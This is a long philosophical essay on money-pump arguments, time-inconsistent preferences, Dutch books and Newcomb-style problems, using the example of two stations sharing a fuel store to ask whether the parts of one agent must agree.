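The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a man called Alex and three types of computer, which we can call red, green and blue. Alex prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red, and he would pay a dollar to swap a computer for one he prefers. He starts with a blue computer and $100. He pays a dollar to swap blue for green, another to swap green for red, and a third to swap red for blue. He now has the type of computer he started with and only $97.

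The trades have to take Alex by surprise to leave him worse off. Suppose he knows that the three offers will come in this order and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can see that if he held the red computer, he would swap it for a blue one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with blue and $97, which he likes less than green and $99. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid one dollar for a computer he prefers.

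In 2020, however, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works even on people who look ahead, and Gustafsson develops the approach in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose Alex owns a red computer and can pay a dollar to keep it and end all trading. If he doesn't pay, a trader will offer to swap it for a green one, and if he refuses, the trader will offer a blue one. Alex knows he would accept blue at the last step, so at the step before he would be choosing between green and blue, and would take green. He would rather have red and a dollar less than end up with green, so he pays, although he could have kept the red computer for free by refusing both offers.

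### Pumps across places and times

Alex's own ranking is circular, but stations A and B can lose fuel in a similar way even if each has a consistent ranking and no outside trader tricks them. Suppose each station values a crate at its own location at 10 and a crate at the other station at 0, and both value each unit of fuel in their common store at 1. The crate starts at B. Station A uses a unit of fuel to have it sent to A, and gains 9 by its own measure. Station B then uses a unit to have it sent back, and also gains 9 by its own measure. After n rounds they have burned 2n units of fuel and the crate is back at B, which both stations rank below never having moved it.

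A person's earlier and later selves can do the same. In a version from forum discussion, someone pays a dollar in 2008 to switch from a reward in 2010 to a different one in 2011. In 2009 her preference reverses, as a hyperbolic discounter's can, and she pays another dollar to switch back. She is two dollars poorer and has the plan she started with. The stations can repeat their exchange until the fuel runs out, but a trader would need a new pair of rewards to take more from her, because she can't go back to 2008.

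The common store matters because it makes the waste a loss to the agent as a whole. With separate stores, A and B would each lose n units, but this would look more like a quarrel between two parties. A bookmaker can similarly profit from a couple who hold different probabilities. A common store can also encourage waste. If the stations will later split the remaining fuel equally, and each cares only about its own share, the sender loses only half a unit for each unit burned. A station would then send for a crate worth only 0.6 units to it.

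### Foresight, locks and promises

If A can send for the crate only once and B can then send for it once, A knows that B would reverse the transfer, so it leaves the crate at B and neither burns any fuel. One reply to the forum example makes the same point about the person in 2008. Her 2009 self acts later and would undo whatever she arranged, so she should keep her dollar.

But foresight can also cause a loss. Suppose the crate is at A, and A can use one unit of fuel to lock it down before B can send for it.

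| What happens | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't lock the crate, and B leaves it | 10 | 0 |
| A locks the crate | 9 | −1 |
| A doesn't lock the crate, and B takes it | −1 | 9 |

A expects B to take an unlocked crate, so it spends fuel on the lock. Both stations would have been better off if A had saved the fuel and B had left the crate alone. This is a small version of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, with a conflict between two parts in place of the circle in Alex's ranking. B would gladly promise to leave the crate alone if A would believe it, because B values the top row at 0 and the middle row at −1.

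People also choose such locks for themselves. *Inconsistency Pays?* (Berg, Eckel and Johnson, 2010) cites a field study from the Philippines in which bank customers who gave inconsistent answers about their preferences over time were especially likely to choose a savings account that restricted withdrawals. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so these customers gave up flexibility and got only the restriction in return.

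Even stations that look ahead may fight over the crate if neither knows which of them will move it last. Suppose the crate is at B again, and after each transfer there is a 1/2 chance that the route closes for good. If both stations always send for the crate, A ends up with it two-thirds of the time, and they burn two units of fuel on average. The expected values are 4.7 for A and 1.3 for B, and neither station gains by giving up while the other continues. If they instead agreed to draw lots with the same odds, and moved the crate only if A won, the values would rise to 6 and 2.7 because they would burn less fuel.

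Critics of the forum example argue that selves with different goals don't have to fight, any more than two people with different goals do. They can bargain, or bind themselves through a third party. But a later self can't send anything back to an earlier one, which limits the bargains they can make. The hyperbolic station described earlier could have 100 units on day 10 or 120 on day 11. Its day-0 self prefers the 120 by a margin of 0.9, but its day-10 self prefers the 100 by a margin of 40, so it would need another 40 units on day 10 to agree to wait. The day-0 self values those 40 units at 40/11, or about 3.6, which is more than the 0.9 it would gain from the bargain. It therefore does nothing and the day-10 self takes the 100, so the two selves disagree without either wasting anything.

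### Is a loss a reason to become coherent?

Suppose Alex looks back and sees that he is three dollars poorer. An objector in a forum discussion asks why this should make him reform. He prefers blue and $100 to blue and $97, but he also approved of every trade that took him from one to the other. Why should he act on that one comparison and ignore the other three? The objector also argues that someone who considers an apple exactly as good as $1, and also exactly as good as $2, is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. By chaining such swaps, they may become indifferent between almost any two things, including becoming more coherent and becoming less so. But, as the objector admits, slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent to everything, and they seem to become more coherent over time.

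The objection is much weaker against the stations, because neither has a circular ranking and both count the burned fuel as a loss. They have a reason to stop moving the crate, but they could do that by agreeing to leave crates where they are, while each still wants supplies for itself. The pump therefore gives disagreeing parts a reason to cooperate, and sharing a utility function is only one way to do so.

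Selves at different times face a further difficulty. The 2009 self can't recover the dollar the 2008 self paid, so she has no reason to respect the plan unless she cares about what her earlier self wanted. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender doubts that she has to care. He thinks that if someone bought a bright orange car and explained that they had preferred one ten years ago, we would find them strange rather than rational.

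It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has gone back to where it started. A money pump works only if the agent gains nothing between the trades that is worth what it gave up. Berg and colleagues discuss men who have a vasectomy and later pay between $5,000 and $15,000 to reverse it. About 500,000 men in the United States have the operation each year, and nearly 10 per cent of them later choose a reversal. These men have paid to do something and paid again to undo it, but they may have had years without worrying about birth control in between. Berg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the men changed their minds, and they see no economic failure in that. Similarly, if A used the crate for a week before B took it back, the agent got a week's use of the crate for its fuel.

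### Did inconsistent people earn less?

Berg and colleagues found that inconsistent people did better than consistent people in experiments with money, whereas we might expect them to do worse if disagreement between earlier and later selves leaves people worse off. In 2002 and 2003 they asked 881 people in Canada to make 40 choices between $65 and a larger sum a month or a year later. The annual return for waiting was 5, 20, 50, 100 or 200 per cent, and the earlier payment came today, tomorrow, in a month or in a year. They counted people as inconsistent if delaying both payments equally changed any of their answers. By this measure 758 people were inconsistent and 123 were consistent.

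The inconsistent people's calculated earnings were $213 higher on average, a large difference given that the highest and lowest totals were $1,159 apart. The totals cover these 40 choices and 32 choices involving risk, with later payments discounted at 5 per cent a year. The advantage hardly changed when Berg and colleagues adjusted for risk-taking and about twenty other factors, such as age and household income.

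They did not adjust for patience, which probably explains most of the result. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting is at least as good as taking the $65 in all 40 choices. Somebody who always waited would be perfectly consistent and get the highest possible score, so inconsistency can't be what raises the score. But many of the consistent people hardly ever waited. When the wait was a month, 302 people gave the same answers whether it began today or in a year. Of these, 109 always took the earlier payment and 69 always waited. Among the 579 whose answers changed, 246 always waited once both payments were at least a year away. Someone who waits only some of the time scores higher than someone who never does. Taking $65 today instead of $195 in a year lowers the total by $121.

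The study also doesn't show whether people's later selves overturned their plans. Berg and colleagues asked all 40 questions in one session, so they tested stationarity, not time consistency. Six months later, 156 participants answered the same questions again, but "today" now meant a different date, so this tested time invariance. The reported results of this second session are also puzzling, because the median participant supposedly changed 57.5 of 72 answers, while answering at random would change only about 36.

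Nobody in the experiment tried to profit from people's preference reversals by trading with them, so the results don't show that a money pump would fail. They do show that consistency is a poor measure of how well people choose when many of them are consistently impatient. Berg and colleagues say they haven't proved that time-inconsistent people are generally better off.

### Which way do people change their minds?

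Other researchers have asked people about the same dates twice, as Halevy did. In a 1983 study by George Ainslie and Varda Haendel, 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme chose between a sum on Friday and 25 per cent more the following Monday. They made the choice several days in advance and could change it on the Friday. Those who changed their minds mostly switched to the earlier, smaller sum, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But in a later study of 38 business students, most switches were to the later, larger sum.

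Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, suspected that the participants in each group had influenced one another. The patients in the first study may also have given their early answers little thought, because they could change them later. Read and colleagues therefore ran two experiments by email, in which people decided alone and had no reason to think their early choices were provisional. Each person chose twice between a smaller and a larger amount, first several weeks before the smaller one was due and then immediately before. People switched to the smaller amount no more often than they switched to the larger one.

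To run the money pump by selling someone a reversal in advance, a trader needs to know which way that person's preference will change. A review on the economics site Econlib argues that if predictably changing one's mind isn't a strong sign of irrationality, it's hard to see what would be. Read and colleagues' results suggest that such changes are less predictable than the theory implies, at least for money. But a trader could still make money by waiting for people to change their minds and charging them a fee, as airlines do when passengers change their flights.

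Money may be a poor test, since people don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little inconsistency in people's choices about money but considerably more bias towards the present in their choices about real work. Read and a colleague found in 1998 that many people who planned to eat fruit in a week's time chose chocolate or nuts when the time came. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this only if we assume that the chocolate and nuts give more immediate pleasure and the fruit is better in the long run. Read and colleagues warn against assuming this just because people switched.

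Those who took the chocolate may not have regretted it later. According to The Psychologist, Read and colleagues cite research in which most people regretted the indulgences they had missed rather than those they had allowed themselves.

### Can non-exponential discounting be rational?

Callender argues that two apparent faults in how we discount the future are less serious than they look. The first is choosing inconsistently over time, which lets others exploit us. The second is changing our preferences merely because the date has changed, which is arbitrary. The best case he can construct for requiring exponential discounting rests on avoiding both faults. Doing so gives us time consistency and time invariance, which together imply exponential discounting under some standard assumptions.

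To exploit a person who is going to change her mind, a trader would have to know that she will, and at what prices, and we rarely meet anyone who knows this. Some departures from exponential discounting may never matter. Someone whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24 might never meet an offer that she would treat differently if her weights were exponential, at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. This is a fair reply to the threat of a clever trader, but it doesn't help when an agent's own parts do the trading, as the two stations did with their crate, or when one part pays for a lock against another.

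Callender answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that people and their circumstances really do change over time. We age, learn and develop new tastes, and we may run short of money. In a study he cites from rural Nigeria, 43.4 per cent of participants were inconsistent over time, but only about half of them also violated stationarity. The others tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a sensible reason to change a plan. He adds that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people who face early death or can't count on their next meal.

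Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about danger can produce this pattern without any conflict between selves. Some of Halevy's students may have had similar doubts about delayed payments. Suppose a depot is equally likely to be safe or to be in an area where raiders have a 1/2 chance of destroying the depot each day. A crate there has a 0.75 chance of surviving one day, 0.625 of surviving two and 0.5625 of surviving three. The first day of waiting therefore reduces the crate's expected value by 25 per cent, the second by 17 per cent and the third by 10 per cent, a decline that resembles hyperbolic discounting. If the depot survives the first day, the chance that it is safe rises to 2/3, and the station then reduces the value by 17 per cent for the next day, as it had planned. Because the station's earlier and later selves agree, nobody can get it to pay to reverse its earlier choice.

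Defenders of the usual standard can answer that this station discounts for danger, and that their rule is only about discounting for time itself. Callender thinks the two are too hard to separate. Everywhere in our world, things age and decay as time passes, so he doubts that we can learn much about how we should choose from the preferences of someone unaffected by ageing and decay.

Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, offers the strongest reply. Suppose you choose one cookie now over two tomorrow, partly because you might not get the two and partly just because now is sooner. Greene argues that we can criticise the second reason, even though it never operates alone, because it is arbitrary and by your own reckoning leaves you with less pleasure overall. Smartt (2022) also thinks that Callender hasn't given enough reason to reject the argument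 from arbitrariness.

But Greene's reply doesn't justify exponential discounting. If nearness is an arbitrary reason to discount, we shouldn't discount for it at all. He says that using this argument to support a constant discount rate is like using an anarchist's claim that all taxation is theft to support a flat tax. He agrees with Callender that if discounting for nearness is permissible, there is little reason to insist that it be exponential.

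Greene's objection applies to people who can't be exploited by a money pump, such as the consistently impatient people in Berg and colleagues' study. It also fits that study's results better, since impatience explains the lower earnings and inconsistency doesn't. However, it requires us to criticise what people want, and not just whether their wants are consistent with each other. Greene accepts that the whole dispute depends on whether we may do this.

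Callender concedes that exponential discounting is the right policy when a person will change very little, as when someone sets an alarm at night to get up for work. A station that runs a fixed program has no tastes to outgrow and doesn't age as people do. If it reverses its plans without having learned anything new, most of Callender's excuses don't apply to it.

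## Must the parts of one agent agree when separate people need not?

Two people can want different things without either being irrational. If a person's earlier and later selves are enough like two people, they should be free to differ too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's forum post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*.

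### One problem with two answers

The post is about a puzzle in which Omega, the predictor from the counterfactual mugging, offers you two boxes. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both anyway, because the closed box is already either full or empty, and the open one adds $1,000 in either case.

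Suppose Omega makes its prediction at 7:05. At 7:00, the causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced her to take only the closed box. By 7:10 she wants both boxes, although she still cares only about money and hasn't looked inside. Hanson saw this as ordinary time inconsistency. For instance, we'd like to commit in advance to punishing people who hurt us, but once the harm is done we'd rather not bother. He said game theorists treat such cases as a problem with the game, not as a failure to analyse it well.

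Yudkowsky replied that he considered dynamic inconsistency always wrong. He wanted a theory from which he could build an AI, and an AI able to rewrite itself wouldn't stay inconsistent for long. But rewriting wouldn't fully fix the fault, because one momentary self would impose its view on all the others. He worked out that a causal decision theorist activated on 11 July 2018 would change itself to take only the closed box if Omega's prediction depended on contact with the agent after that date, and to take both boxes otherwise.

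Yudkowsky's main argument compares times with places. He pictured the whole of space and time as a crystal, with an agent at one spot that has information X and utility function Y. If the rational decision there is to take one box, it can't be to take both at another spot where X and Y are the same, just as 2 + 2 can't equal 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis. He saw no reason to find the contradiction less disturbing between two times than between two places. He also asked whether the pieces of a program would start working against each other if it were spread over so large a volume that light took time to cross it.

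Under causal decision theory, the parts of one agent could disagree even if they had the same aim and the same information about the boxes. Suppose the stations' program must choose between the boxes at one o'clock, and it will take both if either station orders it to. Omega is at B and makes its prediction at 12:05. At noon, both stations know the rules and want the program to get as much money as possible. B's order can still affect the prediction, so B orders the program to take only the closed box. A's order can't reach B until 12:10, after the prediction, so A treats the contents as settled and orders the program to take both. Omega foresees A's order and leaves the closed box empty. At noon, B would therefore pay a great deal to jam A's transmitter.

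A causal decision theorist can answer that these are two problems, because B could influence the prediction and A couldn't. The forum post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* defends a similar view, that the right answer depends on when we ask the question. On its account, you should take both boxes in the moment, but commit beforehand to taking one if you can. A critic responded that anyone building an AI still has to select a program, and that a program which picks the best-looking act at each moment does badly on such problems. The stations' builders likewise lose nearly a million dollars, even if each station answered its own question correctly.

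### What the argument leaves alone

Yudkowsky attached two conditions to the comparison. The agent must have learned nothing that changes X, and it must not be "selfish with temporal deixis", which would change Y. Deixis is the use of words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them and when.

The second condition exempts indexical preferences. Stations that each want supplies "here" have different utility functions over whole outcomes, so they aren't giving two answers to one problem. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter on two different days, because she measures delay from "now". The argument counts only against decision rules that give two answers to one problem. Yudkowsky separately objected to agents that would want to rewrite themselves, and this objection covers some indexical preferences too. But an agent's wish to change its later self doesn't show that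 the later self has made a mistake.

*reflections on prerationality* discusses Hanson's proposal that we treat how we came by our starting beliefs as information about whether to trust them. In that discussion, Hanson thought the case for treating values the same way was much weaker, because beliefs are about the world and shouldn't change when only we change, while values are about us. He called conflicts between a person's selves "unfortunate, but hardly irrational", since one person may have different preferences at two times, just as two people may at one time.

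Somebody objected that if people could easily bind their future selves, it would be irrational to let those selves want something else. The reply was that a slave-owner would also want to mould a slave to share his preferences, but that doesn't tell us how we should treat our future selves. A participant compared the future self with a friend. You might refuse to remake a friend's preferences, even if it took no effort, because the change would harm him by the preferences he has now. A future self doesn't exist yet, so it has no current preferences by which the change could harm it. Station B already exists, so A rewriting B's program would be more like remaking a friend.

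Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply Hanson's comparison to an artificial agent. Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete, transitive and reflexive and it acts to satisfy them. This definition doesn't require the agent to agree with its past self. But Miller and Yampolskiy don't conclude that the agent would be content to disagree, because if it fully approved of its later weights, it would already have them.

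They suggest that a hyperbolic discounter could divide the value of a good t periods away by 1 + t + m, where m is the time since the agent adopted this rule. Later selves would then weigh goods as the self that adopted the rule did. Relativity complicates this remedy, because clocks that move differently can give different values of m. Suppose an agent adopts the rule, sends off a clone at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and meets it again ten years later, when the clone has aged only six years. Each can have 100 units now or 112 in a year. The original values the 112 at 112 × 11/12, or about 103, and waits. The clone values it at 112 × 7/8 = 98, and takes the 100. The rule that keeps each of them consistent over time makes them disagree with each other when they meet, which they could avoid by measuring m on a single agreed clock.

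### The couple and the bookmaker

The philosopher David Christensen's 1991 paper *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* questions whether a sure loss from bets made at different times proves that a person is irrational. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make one against someone whose probabilities will change in certain predictable ways, and many philosophers took this to show that such changes are irrational. Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker can also make one against a husband and wife who hold different probabilities, and nobody thinks that spouses must have identical beliefs.

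For example, a wife puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and her husband puts it at 0.4. A bookmaker offers to sell her a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and offers to buy an identical ticket from her husband for 45 cents. If both accept, the couple lose 20 cents whether or not it rains, because the husband must pay out any dollar the wife wins. They share a bank account, so the table gives the expected change in their joint money.

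| Who bets | By the wife's probabilities | By the husband's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the wife | +5 cents | −25 cents |
| Only the husband | −25 cents | +5 cents |
| Both | −20 cents | −20 cents |

Each spouse expects to do better by betting, whatever the other does. If the husband has bet, the wife would rather accept a certain loss of 20 cents than leave the couple exposed to what she considers an average loss of 25. The husband reasons the same way, even if he foresees her bet. With a joint account, the Dutch book is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither can prevent the loss alone without choosing an option that looks worse, but they can prevent it together by agreeing beforehand not to bet, even if they still disagree about the rain.

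Now suppose the wife is Monday's self and the husband is Tuesday's. Tuesday's self can still offer a promise, but it comes too late to influence Monday's bet. Monday's self can hold back only if she can predict or control what Tuesday's self will do. If the agent's probability fell overnight without new evidence, we might criticise one self for misreading the evidence she had. The same criticism could apply to a husband and wife who had seen the same forecast, so it doesn't depend on the two selves being one person.

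Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, extends the point to groups of every kind. Whenever members differ in beliefs or tastes, an outsider can profit as a go-between. Once the members have made all the trades they want with each other, outsiders can no longer do this, and the group behaves towards them like one coherent agent. But real groups stop short of that because trading costs something. Hanson points out that towns work hard to attract cheap outside businesses. If groups can reasonably live with some incoherence, he argues, so can individuals. He suspects that we demand more consistency from individuals because it evolved as a way of showing off mental ability.

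Hanson's defence of go-betweens works when the members hold their resources separately and each gains by their own standards. It applies poorly to the couple and the stations, because an outsider's profit comes out of the resources they share.

Hanson also asks why a person's birth should matter so much. We expect one person to reason from the same starting beliefs at different times. But ordinary causal connections also link a woman to her younger sister. The chain runs back through the woman's life to her birth, then forward through their mother's life to the sister's birth. Anyone who thinks that agreement must hold along one life but not along this chain has to explain why birth makes a difference.

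### Rationality one moment at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden builds a theory on the comparison between selves and other people. In MIT EECS's *Using reason, again and again*, he says that the locus of rationality is "the time slice, not the temporally extended person", where a time slice is a person at one moment. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* reports the theory's two central claims. Synchronicity is the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Impartiality is the claim that when you work out what to think now, you should treat your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times just as you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

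In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), Hedden replaces two familiar rules about belief over time. The first is to get today's probabilities by updating yesterday's on what you have learned since. Hedden argues instead that your probabilities should depend only on what your present evidence supports. The second is to trust the probabilities you expect to have later. He replaces it with a rule to defer to anyone you regard as an expert, whether or not that person is your future self. On this view, station A should give yesterday's storm estimate from its own log the same weight as an equally reliable one from B.

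Critics replied that much of what we call rational takes time. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of earning a degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stick with it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement that spans time, that we fill in the details of our incomplete plans. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements on extended mental processes such as reasoning. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's particular cases unconvincing but concedes that there may be requirements on such processes, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

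On this theory, whether A and B are at fault for contradicting each other depends on whether they are one agent or two. It is irrational for one agent to believe both that a storm is coming and that it isn't, but not for two agents to hold one belief each. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden (2019) rejects several ways of counting agents and concludes that there are vastly more of them than we supposed. We should choose which ones to assess according to our purposes. Someone insuring the shared stock might assess the pair of stations as one agent, while an engineer looking for a faulty instrument would assess each separately.

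So on Hedden's view the pair of stations can be irrational at a moment even if neither station is, whereas a person's Monday and Tuesday selves can't form an irrational pair. But as with the two amendments to the weight on medicine, observers who move differently can disagree about the timing of events at A and B. If A stops expecting a storm at noon and B stops at five past, they contradict each other for five minutes by their own clocks. For a traveller moving at the right speed, both stop at the same moment and never contradict each other. A theory that assesses the pair at a time therefore needs a convention about whose time to use.

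### Relative to persons but not to times

Henry Sidgwick compared a person's future selves with other people in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An egoist asks why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's. Sidgwick thought a person could just as well ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later, and why he should care about his own future feelings more than other people's. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued in the opposite direction, from prudence to altruism. A prudent person regards the present as one time among others. Nagel argued that we should each similarly regard ourselves as one person among others, and so recognise reasons to help them.

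Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used the parallel to argue against the theory that each of us should do whatever is best for our own life as a whole. He calls this theory incompletely relative because it gives you a special reason to care about your own life but no special reason to care about today. Suppose that on Monday station A can choose one crate at A now, two at A on Friday, or three at B on Friday. Under this theory, A should choose the two crates at A on Friday, because it has a special reason to favor itself over B but none to favor Monday over Friday.

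| What the reasons are relative to | What A should choose on Monday |
|---|---|
| Neither persons nor times | Three crates at B on Friday |
| Persons but not times | Two crates at A on Friday |
| Both persons and times | One crate at A now, if that is what A most wants now |

Parfit's appeal to full relativity challenges anyone who defends the middle row. If "Why should I care, when the pain isn't mine?" is a good question, then so is "Why should I care now, when the pain isn't happening now?" A defender who tells the altruist that reasons depend on who we are has no obvious way to deny that they also depend on when we are.

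The defender can reply that my future pain will at least be mine. Parfit responds by imagining a machine on Earth that destroys a traveller while recording every cell, then radios the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. In a second version, the machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his copy, who has forty years ahead of him and will look after the traveller's family and finish his book. The two men are plainly different people, but Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, so being the same person isn't what matters when we care about the future. Many people can't accept that conclusion, and without it the defender keeps a reason to treat other times differently from other people.

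Stations that follow the top row of the table have coherent preferences. Under the middle row, each station agrees with itself over time but the two stations disagree with each other. Under the bottom row, even one station's successive selves may disagree. Full relativity therefore justifies disagreement between the parts but does not help them agree.

Tyler Cowen and Parfit compared time with space in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Governments often give the effects of a policy less weight the later they occur. Nobody suggests discounting effects by some percentage for every yard of distance, and Cowen and Parfit thought discounting by date was no better justified. At a discount of 1 per cent a yard, one death here would matter as much as about 48 million deaths a mile away, and at 1 per cent a year, one death now would matter as much as the same number of deaths 1,760 years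 from now.

Cowen and Parfit's objection is about whether distance is a reason to care less, not whether the parts of an agent would agree. If both stations discounted by distance from A, they would agree completely, but Cowen and Parfit could still call their shared preferences arbitrary.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives a clear example of a bias that causes no disagreement. Garfield hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation next Tuesday without anaesthetic than next Monday with it, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. All his selves share this preference. Parfit condemned a similar attitude because it responds only to a pain's position in time and draws an arbitrary line. Podgorski answers that whose pain it is isn't part of the pain's own quality either, and few people think it irrational to care more about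 one's own child's pain than a stranger's. The charge of arbitrariness might still succeed, but only if preferences need good reasons as well as consistency with each other.

### How times differ from places

Causation runs from earlier to later, so Tuesday's self can't give Monday's self anything in return for a change of plan. This helps explain why selves at different times can stay in conflict without either being foolish. But stations in constant contact can reward, warn or compensate each other, so if they keep burning fuel in a dispute over one crate, we can fairly ask why neither proposed a truce.

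Memory also runs only from earlier to later. Tuesday's self usually remembers Monday's plan and the reasons for it, so it can carry on without working everything out again. Two people lack this connection, but two stations could have it in both directions if each continuously sent the other a copy of its records. They would then know more about each other's thinking than most of us remember about our own from last week. Sharing records wouldn't give them the same preferences, because each could still judge the combined log from its own location.

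A momentary self may not be an agent at all. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, notes that if an agent must last long enough to reflect or deliberate, a time slice is too short to count. Longer stretches of a life may still qualify. Dietz imagines someone who comes into existence exactly like you, lives through five years just as you do, and then vanishes. That person would clearly be an agent, so it is hard to deny that a five-year stretch of your own life is one too. One could reply that part of a larger agent isn't a separate agent, just as a large part of a house isn't another house.

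We sometimes treat a person's earlier and later selves as separate people. Dietz observes that if you travelled back in time and met yourself, the two of you could play a two-player card game. In a case Dietz takes from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman signs away the estates he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the document. Decades later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to let him revoke it. She might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from her promise.

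Whether each station is an agent on its own depends on where the deliberation happens. Each can normally reach a decision alone, and A would plainly be an agent if nobody had ever built B. But suppose they divide a calculation so that neither can finish without sending three successive questions to the other. If they are ten light-minutes apart, the exchange takes an hour. During that hour neither station alone decides anything about the matter, and the pair is the smallest thing that does. So a part may be too small to be an agent when the division is in space as well as when it is in time. Constant contact can make this happen more often by encouraging the stations to share their thinking.

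*Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* answers Parfit by starting from action. Surgeons sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and in certain experiments the halves then work separately. If the halves sent contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done. Korsgaard argues that you are one person at any moment because you have to act with only one body. She also argues that you deliberate as someone who chooses among your desires, rather than just waiting to see which is strongest.

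She admits that one lasting body could still contain a series of agents, but argues that they are joined because most things worth doing take time. A career, a friendship or even a regular habit requires the person who begins it to count on the person who continues it. Even the simplest action extends some way into the future, so she thinks the idea of a "merely present self" with its own separate interests has no clear content. This is persuasive for people with long projects but less so for the hyperbolic station, which completes an action every time it takes the early delivery, however often it abandons the longer plan.

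In Korsgaard's view, a group that needs to act as a unit can become an agent by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make decisions, as citizens do when they form a state. She also thinks two people who communicate well enough can become one agent for a single activity. Patients with divided brains manage ordinary life partly because the halves find other ways to communicate. When one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too.

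The stations can have this kind of unity because they are in constant contact, and they need it because they share a common stock. They have only one convoy to send, so they must somehow arrive at one order. Their rockets are separate, so nothing forces them to act as one where a launch by one doesn't affect the other. But Korsgaard's unity requires a procedure for reaching decisions, and citizens can share a constitution while voting for opposite things. Her argument therefore gives the stations a reason to pass the plan test but doesn't require them to pass the ranking test.

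### Who is to blame for a loss over time?

DiGiovanni applies Hedden's idea to losses that an agent suffers over a sequence of choices. The agent's earlier and later selves may share all their values, but they have different evidence, and no single point of view has authority over both. The later self controls only its own act, and should choose the best one given what it knows. If the two acts together leave both selves worse off, two agents caused the loss and neither could fully control it, so it doesn't show that either was irrational.

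The couple's bets support this reasoning, since each spouse chose the better option given what the other would do. But DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument about Dallas and Minneapolis, which applied only where the information is the same. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested a way to combine the two. A momentary self that hasn't seen inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem could take only that box, because its choice and Omega's prediction depend on the same reasoning. The same self could refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging because it already knows how the coin landed.

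The cases are harder when the later self has learned something. In another story from Parfit, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to the city only if he can tell that you'll pay him when you get there. Once you arrive, paying gains you nothing. Carlsmith observes that in the desert you would gladly rig up a bomb that would blow off your arm if you failed to pay, and asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies by asking why your mother, who values your life as much as you do, would burn $5 if she met you both in the city and the driver, now harmless, demanded it.

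In the mother's case, the driver rescued you because of what he foresaw about you, and he made no prediction about her. We can add the missing prediction to the stations' case. Suppose a driver rescues A's crew only if he can tell that whichever station receives the bill will pay it. The bill goes to B, which runs the same program, has the same preferences and has just learned that the crew is safe. Refusing now would save money and endanger nobody, but the crew would have died if the program were one that refuses. This is the original puzzle with two places instead of two selves. Contact between the stations doesn't remove it, because B can't send a message to the time before the rescue.

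DiGiovanni objects that paying is the best policy only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know the outcome, and that insisting on that standpoint assumes the updateless view. That seems right, but insisting on the later standpoint assumes the opposite, and we can't tell which to adopt from the fact that two agents are involved.

DiGiovanni's advice to bind a later self applies only when the commitment actually binds that self. Intending to pay isn't enough, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni worries that people mistake their intentions for commitments and so never get the benefits they expect. Stations in constant contact can reduce that risk because they can write the commitment into the program they share, and each can check that the other is still running it.

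## Can parts that already disagree be joined into one coherent agent?

Stations A and B each want supplies "here", and they burn fuel taking the same crate from each other. Since they are in constant contact, they could write a new program together, install it at both stations and check that neither has altered it. They would still have to decide what the program should maximise.

### One weighted sum

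The stations first need to put their old goals in terms that mean the same at both ends. A's "supplies here" becomes "supplies at A", and B's becomes "supplies at B". Both stations then adopt the sum

W = w · u_A + (1 − w) · u_B,

where u_A measures how good A's supplies are, u_B does the same for B's, and w is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a station's supplies are worth the square root of the number of crates it has, so each extra crate adds less than the one before. With equal weights, the best division of twelve crates is six each. If A's weight is twice B's, the best division is ten for A and two for B. In each case the stations have coherent preferences because both rank every outcome by the same W.

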